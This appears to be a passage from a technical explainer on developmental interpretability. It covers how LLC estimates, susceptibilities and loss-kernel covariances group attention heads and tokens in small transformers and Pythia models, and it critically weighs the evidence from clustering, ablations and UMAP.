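The heads' LLC curves look alike early in training and then diverge. To group the heads, Wang and colleagues joined each head's LLC estimates on training text and on code into one list of numbers. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that divides the lists into a chosen number of groups so that each list is close to its group's average. They did this separately for each of the two layers.

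Clustering the heads in layer 1 into two groups separated the two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) from the six multigram heads. Clustering them into four groups kept the induction heads together and split the multigram heads into three pairs: the layer's two bracket heads (1:3 and 1:5), 1:0 and 1:4, and 1:1 and 1:2. The researchers saw no obvious difference in function between the last two pairs. In layer 0, clustering the heads into three groups matched their labels exactly, with two previous-token heads, one current-token head and five multigram heads.

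Random groups of the same sizes would match the labels once in 28 attempts for the two groups in layer 1, and once in 168 for the three groups in layer 0, so coincidence is unlikely. However, the researchers chose the number of groups by looking at the curves. They also tried three other clustering algorithms. With three groups in layer 0, two of these algorithms kept the previous-token and current-token heads together and split the multigram heads. This grouping does better than the one that matches the labels on two of three standard measures of clustering quality. The researchers reasonably think such measures are unreliable with only eight curves per layer, but without the labels it would have been hard to know which grouping to keep.

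They then trained three more networks from different random starting points and assigned each head to the original group whose curve had the most similar shape. The two-group division isolated the induction heads in all three networks, even though two of the networks had only one induction head. The three-group division of layer 0 was correct in only one network. In another, it put an extra head with the current-token head, and in the third it left the current-token head among the multigram heads. In some of these runs, the LLC of the whole network never fell as it had in stage LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found that stage in all five of their runs.

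Multigram heads that have learned more distinct multigrams tend to have a higher final LLC, with an $r^2$ of 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1. The induction and bracket heads in layer 1 have relatively low LLCs. This makes sense if a long list of phrases takes more information to specify than a simple rule. But the two correlations involve only five and six heads, and the number of multigrams counted for each head depends on the templates.

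### Simpler measurements of each head

In *38.2*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said that several other techniques could probably also group the heads. Ablation is an obvious candidate and takes less computation. The effect of ablating a head, tracked over training, distinguishes the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7, though 1:6 stands out less clearly. It also shows that head 0:0 behaved differently from the other multigram heads for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces. When ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, the heads' final ranking by ablation effect is very close to their ranking by LLC. A direct comparison would require running the same clustering on the ablation curves.

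Curvature distinguished the heads less clearly. The sum of a head's Hessian eigenvalues was noisy, and the curve for head 1:6 could plausibly have been grouped with those of the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues also counted how many of the whole network's eigenvalues were above a threshold, which should resemble the LLC estimate more closely. With a threshold of 500, the count stayed between about 8,310 and 8,350 throughout training. This count is almost certainly wrong, so it is weak evidence for or against the method. That many eigenvalues above 500 would add up to more than 4 million, but the estimated sum of all the eigenvalues was in the hundreds of thousands at most.

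### A head that specialises in code

Code contains many repeated names and bits of syntax, but fewer of the phrases common in prose. Wang and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that measuring LLCs on code would give higher values for the induction heads and lower values for the multigram heads in layer 1.

Heads 1:6 and 1:7 finish training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary training text, but 1:6 has a much higher LLC on code. This suggested that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition found in code. When the researchers compared the predictions that worsened most when each head was ablated, those for 1:6 did contain more punctuation and special characters.

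The curves on code also suggested that 1:7 forms several thousand steps before 1:6. To check, the researchers ablated 1:7, so that the network had to rely on 1:6, and tracked the network's in-context learning. It improved at about the time the curve for 1:6 peaked. When they ablated 1:6 instead, it improved at about the time the curve for 1:7 peaked. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the geometry suggested a difference between two heads of the same type and a separate experiment confirmed it.

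It is less clear that the higher estimates on code mean greater complexity. Suppose 5% of the training text is code and the network is at a minimum on both the code and the rest. Any weight change that raises the loss on code by some amount must raise the loss on the training text by at least 5% of that amount. A constant factor doesn't affect the exponent, so the exact LLC on code can't exceed the exact LLC on the training text. The induction heads' estimates were nevertheless higher on code, probably because the sampler works at a finite scale. If a pattern is ten times as common in code, the curvature along a direction it depends on might rise from 2 to 20. With the settings used here, that would raise the direction's contribution to the estimate from 0.12 to 0.38. The estimate therefore partly reflects how often a head is needed for a kind of text, not just how much information the head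 contains.

The comparison with code also worked in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. In one layer, the model's only previous-token head had the most unusual difference between its LLCs on code and on ordinary text. In the next layer, the heads formed two groups, and the group with relatively higher LLCs on code consisted of the induction heads, with one exception. The researchers plotted the differences only for these two layers, so it isn't clear how many heads in other layers would have shown similar differences. Ji and colleagues have since made related measurements in Pythia-1B.

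### The multigram circuit

A single head can predict a simple multigram, but a more complicated multigram may need heads in both layers. The two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model around LM3, so Wang and colleagues looked for coordination between the layers from that point on.

They needed a measurement sensitive only to simple multigrams, and they got one by using a trained one-layer transformer as the source of correct answers. For each text $S$, the loss is the KL divergence from the one-layer model's predictions $M(S)$ to the two-layer model's predictions $f_w(S)$:

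$$L_M(w)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}\left(M(S)\,\|\,f_w(S)\right)$$

During LM3, the LLCs measured with this loss began to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while still rising for those in layer 1. This was surprising because ablations showed that the layer 0 heads helped predict multigrams throughout training. The fall suggested that these heads were losing some simple multigrams as they took on another role.

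The slope of the loss may explain part of the fall. As the two-layer model learns to do things that the one-layer model can't, it moves away from the minimum of $L_M$, and the slope there lowers the estimate. So the researchers tried to confirm the hint in several ways.

Examples of the predictions each head affects showed that some heads had changed roles. After 8,500 steps, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". By the end of training, 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 only helped to complete words like "Santiago". Head 0:7 had earlier helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but by the end it helped to predict the same closing brackets as 1:5.

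The most direct evidence comes from a test on artificial sentences with brackets. The researchers ablated the layer 0 multigram heads and saved the resulting output of head 1:5. They then ran the intact model with this saved output in place of the head's normal output, so the ablation could affect predictions only through 1:5. By the end of training, this substitution made the model worse at closing a quotation inside parentheses but had little effect on parentheses alone. Head 1:5 therefore seems to use information from layer 0 for the nested case. The damage appeared at about the stage of training when the researchers expected the layer 0 heads to change roles.

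Finally, they measured how strongly the two layers' weights were connected. Let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that determines what an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and $W_{QK}$ the matrix that determines where a later head attends. The score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

which is larger when the later head's attention depends on directions to which the earlier head writes. Between the multigram heads of the two layers, this score fell during LM2 and rose together across many pairs during LM4. The researchers call this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit.

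The evidence that the layers cooperate is fairly good, but the account of what the circuit computes is still rough. The test of nesting used only quotations inside parentheses, so it doesn't show that the model has a general method for matching brackets at any depth. It also ablated all the layer 0 multigram heads together, so it doesn't isolate the role of 0:7. Hoogland told Filan that the team still didn't fully understand the model. The learning coefficients suggested where and when to look, but it took ablations, connection scores and reading examples to establish that the layers cooperate and on what kind of text.

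### Choosing the text and naming the function

Data refinement requires somebody to choose the data, and most choices seem to reveal little. Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC of the whole network on children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, and text in English, French and Spanish. The resulting curves were mostly copies of the original, shifted up or down. Only code gave a clearly different curve, and the researchers had a specific reason to expect induction to matter more there. Using the one-layer model as a reference also required an idea of which skill to isolate. A specialism that nobody thought to test for could easily be missed. *Structural Inference* (2025) instead uses susceptibilities to separate the same induction heads from the multigram heads.

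Even with well-chosen text, the curves don't explain how a head works. Unlabelled curves could show that 1:6 and 1:7 develop similarly and that both matter more on code than the other heads in their layer do, though to different degrees. But that description would fit many functions besides induction, including copying repeated names, tracking indentation and closing brackets. Similarly, the curve of the current-token head 0:5 is so distinctive that k-means puts the head in its own group, but the researchers don't fully understand what it does, even after ablating it and reading the affected examples.

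## Can a network's response to changed data reveal its circuits?

Wang and colleagues found a difference between heads 1:6 and 1:7 by measuring their LLCs on code, but they first had to think of trying code. Susceptibilities extend this approach to very many small changes in the data. A susceptibility measures how some property of the weights near the trained ones would respond if the data contained slightly more of a given text, even a single token in one context. Researchers can collect these responses in a table and look for heads that respond similarly, without first guessing what any head does.

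Garrett Baker, George Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Structural Inference* and tested it on the same two-layer language model with the known induction circuit. They took the term "susceptibility" from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field.

### Why the response is a covariance

Let $q$ be the distribution of the training data and $q'$ another distribution, such as computer code. Mixing in a small fraction $h$ of the second gives $q_h=(1-h)q+hq'$. The loss is an average over the data, so it changes in proportion to $h$:

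$$L_h(w)=L(w)+h\,\Delta L(w),\qquad \Delta L(w)=L'(w)-L(w)$$

where $L'$ is the loss on $q'$. The localized posterior for the mixed data uses $L_h$ in place of $L$. An observable $\phi(w)$ is any function of the weights, and its susceptibility is the rate at which its average changes as the mixing begins:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{a}\left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\right|_{h=0}$$

Here $a$ is the same multiplier of the loss as in the LLC estimator.

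It might seem that measuring $\chi$ requires new samples for every change in the data, but one set is enough. The change multiplies the unnormalised probability of each weight setting by $e^{-ah\Delta L(w)}$, which is about $1-ah\,\Delta L(w)$ when $h$ is small. The new average of the observable is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi\,(1-ah\,\Delta L)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-ah\,\Delta L]}\approx\mathbb{E}[\phi]-ah\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\Delta L]-\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\right)$$

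The bracket on the right is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ over the original posterior, so

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$$

The identity is standard in statistical physics, where it relates a system's response to its natural fluctuations. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains it as a reweighting of the sampled settings. Settings that do worse than average on the added text lose weight, and the others gain it. This changes the average of $\phi$ only if $\phi$ tends to vary with $\Delta L$.

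To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a sampler has returned four weight settings. At each one, $\phi$ is the rise in the overall loss, and the last three columns give $\Delta L$ for three texts.

| Setting | $\phi$ | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |

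Each text column averages to zero, so the covariance is the average of the products. For text A it is $(-0.02+0+0+0.06)/4=0.01$, which gives a susceptibility of −0.01. Reweighting the settings directly gives the same result. With $a=30$ and $h=0.01$, setting 1 gains about 6% in weight and setting 4 loses about 6%, so the average of $\phi$ falls from 0.200 to 0.197. Dividing the change of −0.003 by $ah=0.3$ gives −0.01. The loss on text C varies more than the loss on text B, but text C's susceptibility is zero because the variation is uncorrelated with $\phi$.

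When $\phi$ is a rise in loss, multiplying its average by $a$ gives an LLC estimate. A head's susceptibility is therefore closely related to how fast its refined LLC changes as the data shift.

The derivative describes a distribution centred on fixed trained weights and is obtained without training a network on the changed data. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, observes that the framework therefore doesn't test whether a response is reproducible from one continuation of training to another. Truong measured this directly in a small transformer by briefly tripling the penalty on large weights and then letting training continue. The response was highly reproducible over 500 steps. Because the experiment changed the weight penalty rather than the data, it doesn't show whether susceptibilities predict the effect of training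 on changed data.

### Responses to single tokens

The added text can be a single token $y$ following a context $x$. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one prediction, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_{xy}-L)$$

The susceptibility for a body of text is the average of its per-token values. Baker and colleagues checked this by estimating both quantities separately for every head and dataset. They used mixtures containing 10% of the new text, so the per-token averages should have been ten times as large as the susceptibilities estimated from the mixtures. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.958.

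Averages over whole datasets can hide most of the response because positive and negative per-token values cancel. For head 0:0 on ordinary web text, the positive values added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. Per-token values also help explain why a dataset stands out. Head 0:1 had an unusually negative response to code, and more than a quarter of the difference in negative values between it and head 0:0 came from head 0:1's stronger response to the space token, which is very common in code.

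Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a susceptibility as showing whether a head helps or hinders a prediction. When it is negative, changes to the head's weights that harm the network overall also tend to make the token less likely, as they would if the head helps to predict it. They call this expression. When it is positive, such changes tend to make the token more likely, as they would if the head normally lowers its probability in favour of something else. They call this suppression. In the table, the head would express text A and suppress text B.

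The sign of a susceptibility can depend on the context as well as the token. For head 0:0, the token "to" in scientific papers has positive susceptibilities when it is an English word and negative ones when it is part of a typesetting command. For head 1:7, a slash tends to have positive susceptibilities in web addresses and negative ones in constructions such as "and/or".

### Sampling one head at a time

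To tie a response to one head, Baker and colleagues chose as the observable the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights move, as in the refined LLC. This complicates the covariance, because the averages that involve $\phi$ then run over samples in which only the head moves, while the average of $\Delta L$ by itself runs over samples in which all the weights move. Let $\mathbb{E}_C$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ be these two kinds of average, and let $f=L(w)-L(w^*)$. The estimate is

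$$\hat\chi=-\mathbb{E}_C[f\,\Delta L]+\mathbb{E}_C[f]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]$$

which one can rearrange as

$$\hat\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}_C(f,\Delta L)+\mathbb{E}_C[f]\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]-\mathbb{E}_C[\Delta L]\right)$$

The account of expression and suppression describes only the covariance term. The extra term measures how much more the loss on a token rises, relative to the overall loss, when the whole network moves than when the head alone moves, and it can change the sign of the estimate. Suppose moving the head raises the overall loss by 0.5 on average. On one token, the loss relative to the overall loss rises by 0.1 when the head moves and by 0.6 when the whole network moves. The extra term is then $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If the covariance is 0.05, the head expresses the token, but the estimate is $-0.05+0.25=+0.20$, which looks like suppression.

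The complication disappears if the observable is an ordinary function of all the weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, always uses the loss on some dataset. The same set of samples then works for every observable and every change in the data, but the result no longer describes a particular part of the network.

Measuring each head separately also takes a lot of compute. The two-layer model needs 17 sets of samples, one for each of its 16 heads and one for the whole network. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD with $a=30$ and $\gamma=300$, and took 100 draws from each of four chains. At every draw, they computed the loss on every token of interest. The per-token measurements for four trained networks took 16 GPUs 50 hours, or about 200 GPU-hours per network, while training a network took about six GPU-hours.

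They estimate that the cost for one saved model grows like

$$mC(T+kF)$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ is the number of samples (around 100), $k$ is the number of datasets, and $T$ and $F$ are the times for a training step and for a run of the model without training. Ablating the same components on the same datasets takes about $mkF$, so susceptibilities need roughly a hundred times as many ordinary runs, plus the sampling. For all 384 heads of Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, the bill was about \$2,000 and \$5,000 for a single stage of training. In *Patterning in Practice*, the observables were losses on parts of a benchmark, so the model didn't need separate samples for each head, but the measurements still took about 2,000 GPU-hours for a model with nine billion weights.

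Susceptibility estimates have the same sampling problems as LLC estimates, and Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. Later work, including *Towards Spectroscopy*, uses an adaptive variant of SGLD.

### Three patterns in the response matrix

The response matrix has one row for each token in its context and one column for each head. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, scientific papers, emails and court opinions. They rescaled every column to have the same mean and variance, then applied PCA separately to each layer's eight heads. Each principal component links a pattern across tokens to a pattern across heads. They call this way of looking for a network's organisation "structural inference".

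| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Pattern across heads | Pattern across tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | all heads alike | word endings against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | induction circuit against the other heads | word endings against repeated sequences |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | bracket heads and some others | closing brackets at one end |

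The first component is nearly the same for every head. Its values are generally positive on word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative on word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues conclude that this pattern, the strongest, reflects what the network has learned about where words begin and end.

Another possible explanation is the extra term in the estimate. The average over samples in which all the weights move is the same for every head, so it shifts every head's value for a given token in the same direction. Disturbing all the weights should do the most harm to predictions that the trained network makes with confidence, such as "ength" after "wavel". It should do less harm to predictions of the first token of a new word, which is hard to predict anyway, or of a space, which is common enough to remain a reasonable guess. Every head would then have positive values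 on word endings and negative values on word starts and spaces, as observed. The first component may therefore mainly show how fragile each prediction is, and the positive values on word endings needn't mean that all the heads suppress them. One could test this by computing the covariance from each head's own samples alone and checking whether the first component shrinks.

The second component contrasts some heads with others, so a term that all the heads share should affect it much less. It has positive loadings on the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5 and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and negative loadings on all the others. Baker and colleagues interpret this to mean that the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences and suppresses word endings, while the other heads do the opposite.

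This component accounts for very little of the variance. In layer 1, tokens are spread about 16 times as far along the first component as along the second. But a small component can still be reliable, and the same division between heads appeared in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points. Two of those networks have two induction heads and the other two have one. Randomly chosen groups of the right sizes would match the induction heads in all four networks about once in 50,000 attempts. The patterns also changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis on ten different samples of tokens.

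The third component is harder to interpret. It loads positively on five heads, including all three that earlier work had labelled as bracket heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5). A random choice of five heads out of 16 would include all three about once in 56 attempts, so there is probably some connection. But the five also include head 1:4, which had mainly been associated with phrases that combine a verb and a particle, and the evidence for labelling 0:7 as a bracket head was already weak.

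Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis using susceptibilities for whole datasets throughout training, instead of for single tokens at the end of training. The multigram heads of layer 1 again separated from the induction heads, but the circuit no longer appeared as a single component. The second component had head 0:1 at one end and the multigram heads of layer 1 at the other, while the third picked out the induction heads along with 0:2 and 0:7. The separation between types of head is therefore more robust than the grouping of the whole circuit.

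### What people supplied

Neither the sampling nor the PCA used any information about induction, so a computer could have found that five heads respond alike before anyone knew what they do. This makes the result closer to label-free than the comparison of LLCs on code. But people were involved at several other points.

They chose attention heads as the units and analysed the two layers separately. Separating the layers affects how clearly the circuit appears. When Wang and Baker's group later put all 16 heads into one matrix, the second component was broadly positive on layer 0 and negative on layer 1. The circuit's heads still stood out within their layers, but a researcher who didn't already know the circuit might have seen only a difference between the layers.

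To interpret the components, Baker and colleagues looked at the tokens with the largest values and counted how many fitted each of six patterns they had defined: word starts, word parts, word endings, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. An induction pattern is the second token of a pair that has already occurred in the text, provided that it generally follows the first no more than 5% of the time. They also excluded pairs containing some very common tokens. This definition closely matches what an induction circuit does, so the researchers already had the right category when they named the component. Someone without the definition might have noticed the repetition by reading the same tokens, but the researchers didn't test how easily.

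Baker and colleagues also already knew the circuit, and its boundaries are partly a matter of definition. The second component adds the current-token head 0:5 to the usual previous-token and induction heads, and they include 0:5 in the circuit. That could be a discovery about a poorly understood head, but it needs a separate test, such as ablating 0:5 and checking whether the induction heads still attend to the right positions.

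### Why don't susceptibilities match ablations?

Baker and colleagues found a negligible correlation between a head's susceptibility on each token and the change in loss on that token when the head's output was replaced with zeros. They tested heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and on mathematics problems. One might expect the two measurements to be related, with a head that helps to predict a token having a negative susceptibility and its removal raising the loss on that token. The correlation between susceptibility and the original loss on each token was also very small. They take these results as a sign that susceptibilities provide information that the simpler measurements don't.

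In one passage from a court opinion, the susceptibilities of head 1:4 clearly marked the repeated phrases, while neither its ablation effects nor the original loss did. Ablation can also miss a head's role because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for its removal. It moves the network far from its trained state, whereas susceptibilities describe small movements, so the two could reasonably give different results.

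But the low correlation could have less interesting explanations too. Sampling errors would weaken any correlation, although they wouldn't by themselves produce the same grouping of heads in four networks. The first component is probably a bigger problem. It accounts for about 99% of the variation in layer 1, so less than 1% can reflect differences between heads. If the shared part of head 1:2's response was unrelated to its ablation effects, the correlation would be at most $\sqrt{0.0086}\approx0.09$, even if the rest matched them perfectly. For head 0:0 the limit is about 0.22. Removing the first component before comparing responses with ablation effects would be a fairer test.

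If the shared part measures how fragile a prediction is, one might expect it to correlate with the effect of ablation, because ablation should damage fragile predictions more. The lack of correlation is mild evidence against that explanation, though removing a single head is a very different disturbance from moving all the weights.

A second test also failed to support the names "expression" and "suppression". For each head, Baker and colleagues multiplied its output matrix by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, which shows how the head can directly raise or lower each token's score. If negative susceptibilities meant direct promotion, the tokens with negative values should have had positive direct effects. The relationship was very weak, and its direction varied from head to head. The test was crude because it averaged over all of a head's output directions, whether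 or not the head was using them on the text in question, and it ignored effects that pass through later heads. Still, the interpretation of the sign rests mostly on the argument from the formula, and the extra term weakens that argument.

### How the arrangement of tokens develops

Each row of the response matrix gives a token a position in a space with one dimension per head. Tokens are close together in this space if the heads respond to them similarly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows these positions through training for 260,000 tokens from 13 datasets. It plots them with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions to keep neighbours in the original space close together, and colours the tokens by pattern.

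The picture is a long, thin body, because the first component accounts for most of the variation throughout training. The researchers describe four stages, chosen to match the boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues had found with the LLC:

| Step | Variance in first component | Arrangement of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 98.81% | thin body with little sorting by pattern |
| 9,000 | – | word starts and endings at opposite ends, some spaces detached |
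| 17,500 | – | thicker body, repeated sequences on one side |
| 49,900 | 95.19% | clear bands by pattern, spaces attached as a "fin" |

The thickening between steps 9,000 and 17,500 coincides with the formation of the induction heads. It isn't just a product of the drawing, because the share of variance along the second component also rose over this period, from 2.3% to 6.4%, among the tokens that continue a repeated sequence. The average susceptibilities of these tokens rose slowly from around step 2,000, then quickly from sometime before step 10,000. This is broadly consistent with earlier measurements, in which the connections between the circuit's heads strengthened gradually before their attention patterns changed.

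The fin consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines, that follow other spacing tokens, as in the indentation of computer code. Tokens farther out along the fin follow more spacing tokens on average, and some at the edge follow hundreds. The researchers were not looking for such a structure, and nobody had reported it in this model, although several studies had examined the model closely. The fin is therefore a better test of a label-free method than the induction circuit, which the researchers knew about in advance.

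The fin shows that the heads respond differently to spaces after long and short runs. Wang and colleagues propose that the network has developed a way of counting spaces, possibly spread across many heads, but they haven't yet explained how it works. A head that averages over earlier positions could produce the same gradual trend without an exact count, by responding to the share of recent tokens that are spaces, which also grows with the length of the run. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the length of the run while keeping the share the same.

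A fin appeared in all four networks, so it isn't an accident of one training run, but the spaces detached from the main body in only two. The fin may also depend on how the text was divided into tokens. The model's small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens, while other vocabularies merge them with words or with each other. In *Patterning* (2026), retraining on altered data stunted the fin and produced a similar one for brackets, which is further evidence that the fin reflects something learned from the data.

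### What a projection can and can't show

No flat picture can preserve all the distances between points in 16 dimensions. UMAP prioritises local neighbourhoods, so tokens that lie close together in the picture are usually close in the original space. But the distance between two separate groups means little, and the size of a group doesn't show how spread out its members are, because UMAP tends to draw dense and sparse regions at similar densities. It can also split a continuous cloud into apparent clusters.

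UMAP's main setting is the number of neighbours it uses for each point. Wang and colleagues drew their pictures with 45, but as a precaution they also tried values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in every version. For the fin, they also confirmed from the original susceptibilities that the average response to a space changes with the number of spaces before it.

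The fin also shows why they didn't rely on PCA for the drawing. The first three principal components account for 98.4% of the variance, but when they are plotted, the fin's tokens sit in a dense central cluster and no fin is visible. The structure must lie in later components, each of which accounts for at most 0.33%. UMAP made the fin one of the most prominent features of the picture, but the picture doesn't show how small a part of the overall response it is, or which heads produce it.

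This analysis also relies on human judgement. UMAP places the points without any information about what the tokens are, but people noticed the fin, helped by the separate colour they had given spacing tokens. They then had to read examples to find out how the spaces inside it differed from those outside. *Towards Spectroscopy*, by many of the same researchers, uses UMAP only as an illustration. It first removes the component that all the heads share, then uses an algorithm to search for clusters in the original space, finding 510 in Pythia-14M.

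## Can the same responses sort data by how the network processes it?

Researchers can use the response matrix to compare tokens as well as heads. If a network predicts two tokens with the same mechanism, changing the weights in that mechanism should affect the loss on both, whereas the losses should vary separately if the mechanisms differ. Grouping tokens whose losses respond alike might therefore sort text by how the network processes it, without anyone listing the kinds of processing beforehand.

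### Grouping tokens by their gradients

The simplest version of this idea needs no sampling. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not. If two predictions use the same skill, they depend on the same weights, so the gradients of their losses should point in similar directions.

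One experiment tested this on a small model in the Pythia family, with 19 million weights outside its token embeddings. The gradient was computed for each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1, and rescaled to length 1. The angle between each pair of gradients was converted into a similarity score, and spectral clustering used these scores to divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups. With 400 groups, many were coherent. Most groups contained a single next token, usually predicted for a consistent reason, but in one group the next tokens were different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence.

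Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. It puts each token in one group, which assumes that each prediction uses one skill. They consider this unrealistic because the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, as if several skills contributed. They also predicted how quickly group sizes should fall from largest to smallest. The measured exponent was −1.24 and the predicted one −1.08, but with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, this result only weakly supports the prediction.

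### From gradients to covariances

Sampling offers another comparison, which is how the losses on two examples vary together over the localized posterior. Suppose the overall loss is quadratic and the loss on each example is roughly linear near the trained weights. The covariance is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)\approx\sum_k\frac{g_{ik}\,g_{jk}}{a\mu_k+\gamma}$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the gradient of example $i$ along the $k$th eigenvector of the Hessian, and $\mu_k$ is the curvature there. With $a=0$, the samples are uniform noise around the trained weights, and the covariance is proportional to the dot product of the gradients. Comparing gradients is therefore a special case. With $a>0$, steep directions count for less.

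This can reverse the result. Suppose $a\mu_k+\gamma$ is 100 along one direction and 2 along another, and two examples have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. The cosine between the gradients is 0.8, so they look similar. But the covariance is $9/100-1/2=-0.41$, which gives a correlation of −0.69. The gradients agree along the steep direction, which matters to much of the data, and disagree along the flatter one.

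In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compute this covariance for every pair of examples, usually rescaled to a correlation. In theory, the covariance between losses on two different tasks is zero if the tasks use separate weights and the overall loss is the sum of a term for each task, because the localized posterior then splits into two independent distributions.

They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. Across 10,000 examples, covariances between examples from different tasks were close to zero, while those between examples from the same task were much larger. A UMAP plot showed one cluster for addition, one for division and a small third one for dividing zero, where the answer is always zero. A single score for each example, based on how sampling changed its loss, separated the tasks with an AUC of 0.931,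 meaning it would correctly order a randomly chosen pair, one from each task, 93.1% of the time.

This agrees with the theory, but the test was easy. Adam and colleagues gave each task its own input tokens to encourage separate mechanisms, so at least the input embeddings were separate, and the tokens alone are enough to sort the examples perfectly. They acknowledge that they don't understand the network well enough to know whether its two mechanisms use different weights. The small third cluster is more interesting because its examples use the same tokens as the rest of division but need no real calculation.

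They also computed the kernel for Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images. This took three hours on four GPUs. Images with highly correlated losses often shared a colour, texture or shape. For example, a fluffy coat was close to fluffy animals. The UMAP plot separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and had smaller regions for dogs, birds and musical instruments. This layout broadly matched WordNet, the human-compiled hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels.

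Images with the same label might have correlated losses simply because the classifier must raise the same output for each. To reduce this effect, the researchers removed links between such images before drawing the picture. An untrained network showed no coherent structure, so the images and architecture alone don't produce the groups seen after training. During training, animals separated from objects first, and finer groups followed. Still, any classifier that learns these labels probably has to treat dogs more like other dogs than like cars. The picture shows which distinctions the network has learned, but not how it makes them.

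### Predicting the influence of training data

The same covariance can estimate how much a training example affects a prediction. Influence functions, a standard tool in statistics, ask how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist when some curvatures are zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by using

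$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

over the localized posterior. A negative value means that giving more weight to example $i$ should lower the loss on example $j$. This is a susceptibility whose observable is the loss on one example, instead of the overall loss as one head moves. To first order, it agrees with the classical formula after adding a constant to every curvature, a common way to make the Hessian invertible.

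In Pythia-2.8B, losses were strongly correlated for related words such as "She" and its French translation "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". These pairs are encouraging because the tokens differ, unlike in most of Michaud and colleagues' groups. But they are selected examples, so they don't show how often related words would stand out from unrelated ones.

Tests against retraining are more informative because they compare the predictions with what happens when the training data change. Kreer and colleagues report that their method predicted these effects about as well as the best existing approximations, and often better. For Inception-v1, it often identified the same or similar influential images as EK-FAC, an influence method based on a refinement of K-FAC. EK-FAC takes less compute when there are many whole-document queries, but it needs a separate pass for each token,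 while the sampling method compares all pairs of tokens at once.

The retraining results support the claim that covariances carry information about training, but they don't establish that two examples that strongly influence each other share a mechanism. One example could affect another by changing how often the network predicts a certain word, even if the network detects the two contexts in different ways.

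### Patterns in the text

One proposed explanation for why different tokens have similar susceptibilities starts from patterns in the text. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) build a matrix of the probability of each continuation given each context, with a column for each context and a row for each continuation. They multiply each column by the square root of its context's frequency, then apply the singular value decomposition. Each resulting mode pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

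Suppose a tiny language has three equally common contexts. "In order" and "in response" are always followed by "to", and "in front" is always followed by "of". The decomposition is:

| Mode | "in order" | "in response" | "in front" | Continuation | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | "to" | 0.82 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | "of" | 0.58 |
| C | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | none | 0 |

Mode A captures what the first two contexts have in common, while mode C captures the difference between them, which has no effect on the next token. Real text contains similar patterns. In the Pile, a large text dataset used to train the Pythia models, one of the strongest modes for two-token contexts links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the continuation "to". Other strong modes involve closing brackets and line breaks.

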